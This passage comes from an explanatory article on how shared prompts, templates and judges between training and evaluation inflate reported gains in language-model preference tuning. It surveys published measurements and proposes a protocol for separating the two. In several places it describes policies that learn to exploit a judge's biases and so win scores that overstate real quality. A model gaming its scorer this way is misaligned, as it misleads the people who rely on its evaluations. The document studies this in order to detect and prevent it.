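| About 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout improved the late scores at all three model sizes, by up to 3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 points on ResearchQA. The peak scores were nearly tied with and without dropout, so its main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more. On ResearchQA, training with the full rubric peaked at 67.5, ten points above the best late score with dropout. But a team needs a reference judge, or some other independent signal, to know when to stop.

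Dropout also left much of the original problem in place. On HealthBench-Hard, the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected fell only from 40.4% to 37.2%. On ResearchQA, it fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, such as "well organized" and "has a clear structure". If each is independently left out half the time, both are missing only a quarter of the time, so a trick that satisfies both still earns a reward on three steps out of four. Yang and colleagues got better results when they left out similar criteria as a group.

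### A different but related scorer

Research on machine translation shows why using one scorer for training and another for evaluation may not be enough. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls it metric interference when the same or a related metric influences a system's output and is then used to evaluate it. Translation is a useful test case because researchers have many automatic metrics and a long record of human ratings to compare them with.

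Pombal and colleagues had a model produce 20 candidate translations of each sentence and used a metric to choose one. When they used COMET, which scores translations with a trained language model, the average COMET score for English-to-Chinese translations rose from 87.22 to 88.38. By a rule of thumb from ordinary comparisons, a gain of more than one point means that people would prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. But chrF, which counts short runs of characters shared with a human translation, fell from 43.23 to 39.75.

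The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, since a good translation can use different words from the reference. Several other neural metrics improved, but they may have improved for the same reason as COMET.

BLEURT, another neural metric, gives individual translations scores that correlate at 0.75 with COMET's. When BLEURT was used to choose the translations, COMET's scores became inflated relative to chrF's, much as they did when COMET was used, but by less. Pombal and colleagues attribute this to the two metrics' similar training data and design.

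Two accurate scorers will be correlated because they agree about quality. Correlation becomes a problem when they also agree about things other than quality. Suppose training with one judge raises its score by 12 points: 4 from better answers, 5 from a bias it shares with a second judge, and 3 from a bias specific to the first judge. The second judge's score would rise by 9 points, which would look like independent confirmation even though 5 of those points come from the shared bias.

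In the 2024 WMT evaluation, an annual comparison of translation systems, one system used COMET to choose its translations. It came first in all eleven language pairs in the organizers' automatic ranking, but human raters disagreed with that ranking. The automatic ranking was based on two other metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi, so the result was not simply due to using the same metric to choose and score the translations.

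Pombal and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of that system and its competitors, and found that replacing COMET with another neural metric did not help. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with people about which system is better, COMET scored 0.828 and the three neural alternatives scored about 0.820 to 0.822. ChrF, the least related metric, scored only 0.596, so an independent metric can still measure quality poorly.

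MintAdjust, a proposed correction, learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET didn't choose. It then replaces the suspect system's COMET score with the predicted one. Its overall agreement with people was practically the same as COMET's. Among the best systems, its agreement was slightly higher, at 0.685 compared with 0.678 for COMET.

Language models used as judges behave similarly. When Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade answers, chose among Chinese-to-English translations, the average grade it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78. Evaluating with a different judge doesn't always help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a policy trained with a fine-tuned Qwen judge also scored very highly on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, although its answers weren't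 good enough to justify the score. The two judges were indirectly related, because the Qwen judge had learned from GPT-OSS-120B, which, like GPT-4.1, is an OpenAI model.

The choice of evaluation judge can also determine which training method appears better. Raychev and colleagues compared training with judges that give a verdict immediately and judges that reason first. Their reference judge, Gold, rated the policies trained with immediate judges higher in seven of eight settings. Gold is a Qwen model that also gives its verdict immediately. When a different Qwen judge compared answers from two of the settings, it chose the policies trained with immediate judges in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 63%). This result neither confirms nor contradicts Gold's ranking.

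### When a judge's approval reflects real quality

A related judge may give a policy a high score because the policy is good, so a high score is not necessarily inflated. If the judge can recognize good answers, training a policy to score well with it should produce better answers, and an accurate evaluation should show the improvement.

Research on self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, gives this argument some support. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known correct answers to separate justified preferences from mistaken ones. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but largely because those answers were better. Harmful bias remained mainly on questions the judge itself answered badly.

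Even some of that apparent bias may be uncertainty. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where a judge's own answer was worse than the alternative. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and repeated the comparison. If the judge is just as likely to choose the other model's bad answer, its errors come from difficulty with the question rather than a preference for its own answers. This difficulty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they measured, and about half of the earlier findings they tested were no longer statistically significant after correcting for it.

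The control also changed which models looked most biased. On AlpacaEval, when its own answer was the worse one, the smallest Qwen 2.5 judge still gave it an average probability of 49.8%, compared with 22.3% for the 32-billion-parameter judge. Subtracting the rate for other models' bad answers reduced the small judge's bias to about zero, because it had mostly been guessing. The large judge's bias fell to 11.9 points, about half of its apparent bias before the control.

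Preference leakage is harder to explain as uncertainty or real quality. In Li and colleagues' experiments, two judges compared the same pairs of answers, and each tended to favor its own policy. If one policy were better, both judges should have favored it, and if the judges were guessing, neither should have consistently favored its own. The disagreement must come from differences in what the judges reward, though one judge's standards may be closer to what people want.

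The argument that higher scores reflect real quality is strongest for questions with definite answers. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics and more on writing and programming. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found less bias on HealthBench's instruction-following criteria, which are easier to verify. It also found large differences between models, with Gemma 4B overrating its own answers by nearly 11 points and Llama models showing no strong preference for their own.

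Using a judge in a system can also produce a real improvement that the same judge then overstates in evaluation. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* with 60 search systems from a 2024 competition. They used a judge called Umbrela to reorder each system's results, putting the passages it rated most relevant first. Human assessors found that this generally improved the results.

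They then used Umbrela to evaluate the reordered results, and it gave twelve systems scores above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 when evaluated with people's relevance judgments. This is an extreme case, because the systems used exactly the labels that later determined their scores. A policy that learned from a judge would match it less closely.

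The ranking of the systems also became less reliable. Umbrela and the human assessors disagreed about which of two systems was better in 8% of pairs before the reordering and 18% afterwards. Among the top 20 systems, the reported rank correlation of 0.44 corresponds to disagreement on about 28% of pairs. The reused judge was least reliable when comparing the best systems, which a new method usually has to beat to count as progress.

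## Estimating how much of a reported gain is inflation

Dietz and colleagues could measure how much Umbrela inflated the scores because human assessors had rated the same search results. Most papers on preference tuning lack a second set of ratings like that, so readers have to estimate what the reported score would have been without the overlap.

There are four ways to estimate how much of a reported gain is inflation. The most direct is for the developer to retrain the model without the overlapping data. With only item-by-item results, an evaluator can compare the gain on the full suite with the gain on the items that don't overlap with the training data. With only overall scores, they can compare the reported gain with the gain on another suite. An evaluator comparing several models can first train all of them on the same task-relevant data.

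### Retraining without the overlapping data

If $S_{\text{with}}$ is the score after the original training and $S_{\text{without}}$ is the score after the same training minus the overlapping items, the estimated inflation is

$$I = S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}.$$

Retraining the model without the overlapping items gives an estimate that follows from the definition of inflation, so it needs fewer assumptions than the other estimates. Deleting items also leaves less training data, which can itself lower the score. To allow for this, the developer can train a control model after deleting the same number of random items. Suppose the original model scores 70, the model without the overlapping items scores 66, and the control scores 68. Having less data accounts for two of the four lost points, so the estimated inflation is two points.

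Chance also complicates the estimate. Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of one point. The 95% margin of error on the difference between training with the overlapping data and without it is then about 2.8 points with one run of each, or about 1.2 with five. When Skywork retrained its reward models without most of the overlapping data, their scores rose by about half a point. The estimated inflation was therefore slightly negative, but well within these margins.

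To remove the effect of the overlap, a developer has to retrain from a version of the model that predates the overlapping data. Continuing to train the exposed model on clean data is not a substitute. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, the model exposed to half of each benchmark had almost the same average score after four more epochs on clean data, at 47.5 compared with 47.2.

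### Adding whole benchmarks on purpose

The same comparison also works in reverse, by adding overlapping data to a clean training set. When the same researchers put three copies of six whole benchmarks into the fine-tuning data, the copies made up 27% of the examples. The resulting average gain of 10.8 points hid large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | 15,000 clean examples | 10,000 clean examples plus the benchmarks | Difference |
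|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 50.8 | 58.5 | 7.7 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 41.7 | 59.1 | 17.4 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 10.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 18.3 |

The average gives each AIME set as much weight as OlympiadBench, which has more than 20 times as many questions. Weighting every question equally gives a difference of 9.9 points.

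The choice of clean model affects the estimate more. A separate model trained on only 10,000 clean examples averaged 38.4. The contaminated model scored 14.9 points higher on average and 14.3 points higher on AMC23, where the first comparison shows no effect. So the inflation is about 10.8 points if the developers would otherwise have used 5,000 more clean examples, and about 14.9 if they would have left the benchmarks out without replacing them. Either figure may include some real learning, because worked solutions to hard problems can teach mathematics as well as give away answers. Measuring how much would require testing the models on new problems.

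Leaked correct answers might have inflated scores more than these copies did, because some of the training solutions were wrong. For the runs with half of each benchmark, a stronger model, QwQ-32B, wrote those solutions. It solved only 57% of the Minerva problems within 64 attempts, and when every attempt failed, the researchers kept an incorrect solution.

The effect also depends on the model, so there is no fixed rate for converting exposure into inflation. When finished reasoning models were fine-tuned on half of each benchmark, their average gains ranged from 2.7 points for a DeepSeek model based on Qwen to 11.8 for one based on Llama.

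In the experiment closest to preference tuning, the policy saw the benchmark questions only during reinforcement learning. This did not change the average score significantly compared with reinforcement learning on clean questions (−0.8 points for a Qwen policy and +2.2 for a Llama policy). Training was short, and a longer run might have had a larger effect.

### Comparing the full suite with its clean part

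Retraining is expensive, and outsiders usually can't do it. If they know which items overlap, they can use the estimated performance gain, the measure that Singh and colleagues used to compare search settings. If a share $c$ of the items overlap, and the model's accuracy is $a_o$ on those items and $a_c$ on the others, the estimated gain is

$$S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{clean}} = c\,a_o + (1-c)\,a_c - a_c = c\,(a_o - a_c).$$

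Suppose a suite has 400 prompts and 90 of them, or 22.5%, overlap with the training data. That is about the share of RewardBench that matched Skywork's original data. The model gets 81 of the 90 right (90%) and 248 of the other 310 (80%). Its full score is

$$0.225 \times 90 + 0.775 \times 80 = 82.25,$$

and the estimated gain is 2.25 points. With so few prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points either way.

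Singh and colleagues use a more cautious test of whether a gain could be chance. They divide the gain by the standard error of the score on the clean part. Here that standard error is about 2.2 points, so the result is 1.0 and the gain would not count as significant. The test is stricter than necessary because the full suite includes the clean prompts, so the two scores rise and fall together.

A bigger problem is that the estimate is only right if the model would have done equally well on both parts without the overlap. The overlapping prompts may be easier, perhaps because well-known questions get copied more often. A control model that has seen neither part can help. If its accuracy is $b_o$ on the overlapping items and $b_c$ on the others, the corrected estimate is

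$$c\,\big[(a_o-a_c)-(b_o-b_c)\big].$$

If the control gets 88% of the overlapping prompts right and 80% of the others, the estimated inflation falls from 2.25 points to 0.45. If it gets 75% of the overlapping prompts right and 80% of the others, the overlapping prompts are harder than the rest, and the estimate rises from 2.25 points to 3.4.

In Singh and colleagues' results, this estimate varies widely by benchmark and model. For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 25 on Big Bench Hard, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. On COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, the searches flagged up to about half of the items, but no model had a measurable gain. Smaller models also gained less. For the Pythia models, lenient search settings flagged up to 90% of the items in some mathematics and programming benchmarks, but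 there was no significant gain.

The largest figures are probably somewhat too high. For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues chose the threshold at which the gain was largest relative to the noise, which favors thresholds where chance inflated the gain. Big Bench Hard also combines many different tasks, so if the flagged items came mostly from the easier tasks, difficulty would explain part of the 25 points.

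### How far the overlapping share limits inflation

A model can benefit from memorizing an item only if the item was in its training data. If it would have scored $b$ percent on the overlapping items without memorizing them, memorization can add at most

$$c\,(100-b)$$

points to the full score. In the invented case, if the model would have scored 80% on those prompts anyway, the limit is 4.5 points. Even if it would have got every one of them wrong, the limit is 22.5. A reward model that chooses between two answers gets about 50% by guessing, so for a reward model that could otherwise only guess, the limit is 11.25.

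This is useful for ruling out explanations. If a careful search finds three copied prompts in a suite of 500, memorizing them can account for at most 0.6 points of a gain. The limit depends on the search, since any copies it missed also belong in $c$. Missed copies are also counted in the supposedly clean part, where they raise $a_c$ and make the estimated gain too small.

The limit doesn't apply to shared categories, templates or judges, because those can affect every prompt in the suite. Suppose that, in the same invented case, practice on the suite's templates had raised accuracy on the clean prompts from 74% to 80%, and that the model would also have scored 74% on the overlapping prompts without the shared prompts and templates. Its full score would then have been 74%, so the overlap added 8.25 points. Comparing the full suite with its clean part would show only 2.25 of them. The other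 six points are inflation if the developer claims a general ability, but not if the claim covers only prompts that use those templates.

A judge's biases also affect copied and new prompts alike, so they leave no difference between the two parts of the suite.

### Comparing gains on two suites

To detect an effect on every prompt, the comparison has to go outside the suite. One option is to find a similar suite that shares nothing with the training data and subtract the gain there from the gain on the shared suite. With $S_0$ for the score before tuning and $S_1$ for the score after it,

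$$I = (S_1-S_0)_{\text{shared}} - (S_1-S_0)_{\text{unshared}}.$$

This is right only if the policy would have gained the same number of points on both suites without the overlap. Pyatkin and colleagues' scores for Tulu-DPO, the version of Tulu 3 8B that they trained on IFEval's templates and IFTrain, show what happens when that isn't true. With IFEval as the shared suite and IFBench as the unshared one, the estimate is

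$$(92.2-81.1)-(44.6-25.5)=11.1-19.1=-8.0.$$

It is hard to believe that training on IFEval's own templates lowered the gain on IFEval by eight points, as a literal reading implies. The policy started so high on IFEval that it could gain at most 18.9 points there, compared with 74.5 on IFBench. On IFEval's formatting constraints, it gained 5.0 of a possible 5.8 points.

On other scales, the gain was larger on IFEval, the shared suite. Training removed 59% of the policy's failures on IFEval and 26% of those on IFBench. Statisticians often compare changes near a ceiling using the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rose slightly more on IFEval (1.01) than on IFBench (0.86). When the sign of an estimate depends on the scale, the two suites are too different for the comparison to be very useful.

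Matching parts of the two suites by starting score wouldn't solve the problem. Among the categories that Pyatkin and colleagues list separately, the policy's lowest starting score on IFEval was 68.6, for length, well above its highest on IFBench, which was 45.3, for counting. IFBench was also not a fully independent comparison, because the training included IFTrain.

The error can also go the other way. For the two models that Wei and colleagues trained only on mathematics, the same formula would give inflation estimates of 3.3 and 6.3 points.

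A developer could improve this estimate by randomly dividing 50 constraint templates into two sets of 25, training one policy on each set, and testing both policies on all 50. Each template would be familiar to one policy and new to the other, so differences in difficulty would largely cancel out. If both policies averaged 80% on familiar templates and 72% on new ones, familiarity would add about eight points to the score.

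### Training on Chatbot Arena data

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, LMArena's public leaderboard, ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers whose models take part can collect many of these questions, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment on how much that helps them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes three fine-tuning runs from the same 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Chatbot Arena conversations. The rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual data. Each run had 1,300 steps of 128 examples, so more Arena data meant less of everything else. GPT-4o then judged the models on ArenaHard, whose 500 prompts also come from Chatbot Arena, by comparing each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B.

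| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper correctly reports a 112% improvement, a rise of 26.4 points from 23.5%, but the percentage is large partly because the starting point was low. The same 26.4 points would be a 44% improvement for a model that started at 60%. Most of the gain came with the first 30% of Arena data. The further rise of 7.2 points is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about six points, and there was only one run of each kind.

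Memorized prompts probably explain only a small part of the gain. Of the Chatbot Arena prompts collected in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. If 9% of ArenaHard's prompts had been in the training data, memorization could have added at most about seven points to a win rate of 23.5%. The true overlap could be higher if the training data covered many months, but it would have to be about 35% to account for the whole gain.

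The rest could be a real improvement on the kinds of questions Arena users ask, or a style of answer that GPT-4o overrates. MMLU can't separate these explanations because it tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The slight decline in the MMLU score does suggest that the benefit was narrow, and the researchers interpret it that way.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* fairly objects that the 112% gain was measured on a fixed set of 500 prompts and judged by a language model instead of human voters, so it doesn't show that a model would gain as much on Chatbot Arena itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that ArenaHard's results correlate at 98.6% with human preference rankings from Chatbot Arena. But a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model newly tuned on Arena data, especially if the tuning brings its style closer to what the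 judge scores highly.

### Picking the best of several versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also examines what developers gain by testing several versions of a model in private and publishing only the best score. This kind of inflation can occur even when the training data doesn't overlap with the evaluation prompts.

Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069 on Chatbot Arena. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the difference could easily be chance, but a developer who published only the higher score would still benefit from the difference. A margin of 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10, so the best score among twenty identical copies should be about 19 points above the model's true score, on average.

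The paper's own simulation gives larger but inconsistent estimates. The gain is about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. LMArena replies that the result depends on how much variation the researchers put into the simulation, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. In real use the versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead reflects a better model.

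LMArena adds that the advantage fades as people cast new votes after a model's release. It can't fade on a fixed evaluation suite, because the prompts stay the same and the winner's score still includes any luck it had with them.

### Giving every model the same task data

The last estimate is for comparisons between models. One model may be ahead because its developers gave it more practice on the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, propose giving all the models the same task-specific training and then comparing them again. If model A leads model B by $L$ points before this training and by $L'$ points after it, the part of the lead due to unequal practice is

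$$I = L - L'.$$

They tested this on 56 base models, meaning models without instruction tuning, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Newer models seemed to make better use of the computing power spent on pretraining them. To measure how much better, they fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon,$$

where $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is its pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing and $\epsilon$ is random noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is therefore the newer models' average lead over older ones with the same compute.

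They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. To check the method, they gave some of the older models extra training to create a lead, then tried to remove it the same way.

| Comparison | Lead before | Lead after the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
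| Newer over older models, GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without extra practice, MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with and without extra practice, GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

The remaining differences were not statistically significant. Older models improved much more than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar training.

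Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the newer models' lead on MMLU. Those models seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests without knowing much more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in two formats. When the evaluation measured which answer a model considered most probable, older and newer models differed by no more than 1.2 points. When the same questions were presented as multiple choice with four options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to the probability format cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8.

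The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 problems teaches mathematics as well as the format of the test. If one company's models were ahead because it had found better ways to teach them mathematics, this training could erase that lead too. The estimate is therefore better understood as the share of a lead that task practice can explain, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such practice as cheating.

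The same method works for preference tuning. Suppose a new tuning method scores 85 on a test of constraints and an older one scores 78, but only the new method's training data included constraint prompts. After both policies train on the same large set of constraint prompts, they score 88 and 86. The gap has shrunk from seven points to two, so five of the original seven points came from the data and at most two came from the tuning method.

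*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that can be used when good task data isn't available. Each model gets one example from the benchmark and then reinforcement learning on the remaining questions, the same ones it answers in the final evaluation. This made the ranking of models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more consistent. The method works by exposing every model to the test, so the final scores are useful for comparing those models with each other but not with anyone else's results.

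Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark by choosing pretraining text that resembles it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that models trained this way matched a strong baseline with 55% of the compute. Choosing text to suit a single benchmark often lowered scores on others.

### Measured effects by kind of overlap

The table lists each effect in the units the researchers used. An average would be meaningless because points of accuracy, win rate and rating are different units, and several of the figures include real improvement. A positive number means the score was higher with the overlap.

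| Kind of overlap | What researchers compared | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, with solutions | Fine-tuning with and without three copies of six benchmarks | +10.8 points of accuracy, or +14.9 with a smaller clean set | *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* |
| Same prompts, with solutions | Fine-tuning with and without half of each benchmark | +8.8 points (Qwen), +7.4 (Llama) | The same paper |
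| Same prompts, policy's own answers | Reinforcement learning with and without half of each benchmark | −0.8 points (Qwen), +2.2 (Llama) | The same paper |
| Same prompts, in preference pairs | Reward models before and after Skywork removed most matches | −0.6 and −0.5 points on RewardBench | Skywork's own results |
| Matching text in pretraining data | Full benchmark and its clean part, largest Llama 1 model | From nothing measurable to +25 points | Singh and colleagues |
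| Same source | 70% Arena data and none | +26.4 points of win rate on ArenaHard | *The Leaderboard Illusion* |
| Same templates | Gains on familiar and new constraints | 11.1 points on IFEval, 19.1 on IFBench; no usable estimate of inflation | Pyatkin and colleagues |
| Same kind of task | Newer models' lead before and after equal practice | 6.8 points of the lead on MMLU and 18.6 on GSM8K | Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues |
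| Pretraining text similar to the benchmarks | Compute needed for the same scores | 1.8 times less | *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* |
| Same judge | Two judges' verdicts on policies that had copied them | Preference leakage score of 23.6% | Li and colleagues' experiments |
| Choices made by looking at the results | Best of 50 versions and a single version | About +11 rating points | LMArena |

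## Keeping training and evaluation separate

Once a paper is out, it's hard to tell how much of its gain is inflation. The team that trains the policy can prevent much of the problem beforehand, often with a few days' work. A workable protocol has eight steps:

| Step | Overlap it deals with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the prompts behind every model involved | None by itself, but it shows where to look | A day or two of tracing |
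| 2. Split by source or category, not by row | Near-copies, and shared sources or templates among the held-out groups | Less varied training data |
| 3. Decontaminate | Shared prompts | Some useful training data |
| 4. Keep one suite for development and another unopened | Choices made by looking at the suite | A second suite for each skill |
| 5. Grade with a judge from another family, without the training rubric | Shared or related scorers | More judge calls |
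| 6. Add new or private prompts | Copies that the search missed | Writing and labeling |
| 7. Have people grade a sample | Biases that the judges share | Staff time |
| 8. Limit and record uses of the final suite | Choices made by looking at the suite | Fewer chances to check progress |

If a language model rewrites the prompts before the team splits them into training and evaluation sets, versions of the same prompt can end up in both. If someone opens the final evaluation suite to debug the judge, the suite is no longer held out.

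### Listing, splitting and cleaning the prompts

The list should cover the policy's training prompts, the reward model's preference pairs, any examples in the judge's instructions, and the prompts behind any model that wrote or filtered data. It should also give the exact version and sources of each dataset. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI2 traced its public datasets to check their licenses. AI2 dropped the ShareGPT part of UltraFeedback, for example, because users had never agreed to let anyone train on those conversations. A team that traces its data for licensing already has much of what it needs to look for overlap. Few companies disclose what their base models and judges were trained on, so some entries will have to be marked "unknown", which is better than leaving those models off the list.

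Splitting prompts at random often puts near-copies in both the training and evaluation sets, because one customer asks the same thing twice or one template produces hundreds of prompts. Keeping all prompts from the same customer, country, document or template in the same set can avoid this. The right grouping depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. A company that wants to know how its assistant will do with new customers should hold out customers, while a team that claims better instruction following in general should hold out types of constraint.

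This kind of split can still fail if different groups contain the same material, as when two customers paste in the same error message. The held-out groups may also be harder than the training groups. Liu and colleagues tested their job-search policies on profiles from countries they had not trained on, where a low score could reflect a different job market. They mostly controlled for this by comparing each policy with its starting point on the same profiles.

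After the split, the team searches the training prompts for copies and paraphrases of prompts from every suite it plans to report. For Tülu 3, AI2 counted a test prompt as matched if more than half of its tokens fell within eight-token runs it shared with one training prompt. It counted a dataset as contaminated if the dataset matched more than 2% of any suite's prompts. If AI2 was saving that suite for the end, it dropped the whole dataset. If AI2 was using the suite during development, it dropped the dataset only when the model did about as well without the dataset, and otherwise deleted the matching rows. Several rounds of this cleaning caused small drops in performance.

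Under this rule, a dataset that matched 1.9% of a suite would stay unchanged, and several such datasets could together match far more. It's safer to add up the matches across all datasets before applying a threshold. Some matches also need checking, because a training document could contain a test item's passage without its question. *Olmo 3* gives the example of an item that pairs a passage about the Eiffel Tower with a question about when it was built.

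### A development suite and an unopened one

A team that uses a benchmark suite to choose between versions of a model tends to inflate its final score on that suite. To measure this effect, AI2 paired its benchmarks by skill. For example, it used MATH during development and saved DeepMind Mathematics for an "unseen" suite, which covered every skill except safety. It designed the unseen suite's prompts and answer formats separately, aiming to make them closer to how people use a chatbot. Nobody looked at the unseen scores while choosing data, algorithms or settings.

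At the end, AI2 ran earlier versions of the model on the unseen suite as well as the final one, so it could check individual decisions. The following scores are for the 8-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, with and without two kinds of training data:

| Training data | MATH (development) | DeepMind Mathematics (unseen) | IFEval (development) | IFEval-OOD (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
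| Everything | 31.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 17.6 |
| Without the mathematics data | 23.5 | 23.3 | 70.6 | 18.3 |
| Without the persona data | 30.1 | 31.8 | 53.6 | 18.0 |

The mathematics data added eight points on MATH and nine on DeepMind Mathematics, so the gains carried over to another test. The persona data consists of prompts that GPT-4o wrote from the viewpoint of invented people, and nearly 30,000 of them use IFEval's 25 types of constraint. It added 19 points on IFEval and nothing on IFEval-OOD. If AI2 had looked only at the development suite, it would have credited this data with a large improvement in instruction following. Later training, including preference tuning, raised the IFEval-OOD score to 24.3, so some of the progress was more general.

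AI2 also found signs of overfitting to MATH when it increased the amount of preference data. Lambert and colleagues think the main cause was formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, and the policy kept using LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, where it interfered with both the reasoning and the automatic extraction of answers.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers another family of AI2 models, reports that gains on the development suite largely carried over to a held-out one. It recommends that all developers keep some evaluations unseen and declare which ones. But a declaration covers only the team that makes it, so AI2 can't know whether its competitors tuned their models on the benchmarks it held out. If they did, AI2's models could be at a disadvantage.

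A team can use an unopened suite for final evaluation only once. If it changes the policy after seeing a disappointing result, that suite becomes a second development suite, and the team needs a new final suite.

### Judges that took no part in training

For the final grading, a team should change both the judge and its instructions, since either can carry a bias over from training. Liu and colleagues did this, and it reversed the result for one policy, which they had trained without a rule blocking queries copied from a member's profile. The training judge scored that policy 0.09 above its starting point, but the final judge, a Llama model with an extended rubric, scored it 0.04 below.

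Both judges scored the best policy higher than the starting model, but Liu and colleagues say that the training judge inflated the gain by a factor of 2.4. That probably overstates the difference, because the Llama judge gave the starting model a much higher score (0.595, compared with 0.282 from the training judge), which left less room for improvement. If both scales end at 1, the policy made 37% of the possible improvement with the training judge and 27% with the Llama judge.

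A team can separate the effect of a new judge from that of a new rubric by grading the same answers with all four combinations of old and new judge and rubric. For 1,000 answers, that takes 4,000 judge calls instead of 1,000.

Bansal and colleagues trained a policy to rewrite search questions and left the expert rubric out of the final grading. A separate model answered each question from the passages the search had found. Two judges that took no part in training, at least one of them from another model family, then rated the answers from 1 to 10 using a reference answer. Adding the expert rubric to the training reward raised the average rating from 0.743 to 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1.

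The gain is small, but it appeared in both judges' scores and in the retrieval measures. The test is also strong because the judges never saw the rewritten questions, so a rewrite that merely looked good to the training judge would not have helped unless it also found better passages. Both judges used the same reference answers, however, so any mistakes in those answers would affect both sets of scores.

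Separate evaluators can also reveal that a policy got worse at something else. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on preference pairs about whether the text in an image was correct. They then measured text accuracy along with GenEval and two learned measures of image quality, HPSv3 and UniReward. The table shows three of the methods they tested, at one of two sampling settings. FlowDPO adapts direct preference optimization to image generators, rejection sampling fine-tunes on the preferred images, and ThermoDPO is their own method. The last column leaves out text accuracy.

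| Method | Text accuracy | GenEval | HPSv3 | UniReward | Average change | Average change without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 | | |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 | −8.6% | −17.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 | +13.1% | +9.0% |
| ThermoDPO (weighted) | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 | +16.0% | +5.5% |

FlowDPO improved text accuracy, which the training targeted, but the other three measures fell. Han and colleagues rank the methods by the average change over all four measures, which puts ThermoDPO first, but rejection sampling did better on the three that the training didn't target. Papers should report the targeted measure separately from the rest.

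Even unrelated evaluators can miss the same errors. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had models write up to 1,024 translations of each sentence and chose the best with a metric they left out of the final evaluation. For English to Icelandic, scores on all the neural metrics in the final evaluation still rose steadily with the number of candidates, even though the chosen translations often slipped into unrelated languages such as Chinese. Scores on metrics that count matching words and characters dropped sharply for most of the models.

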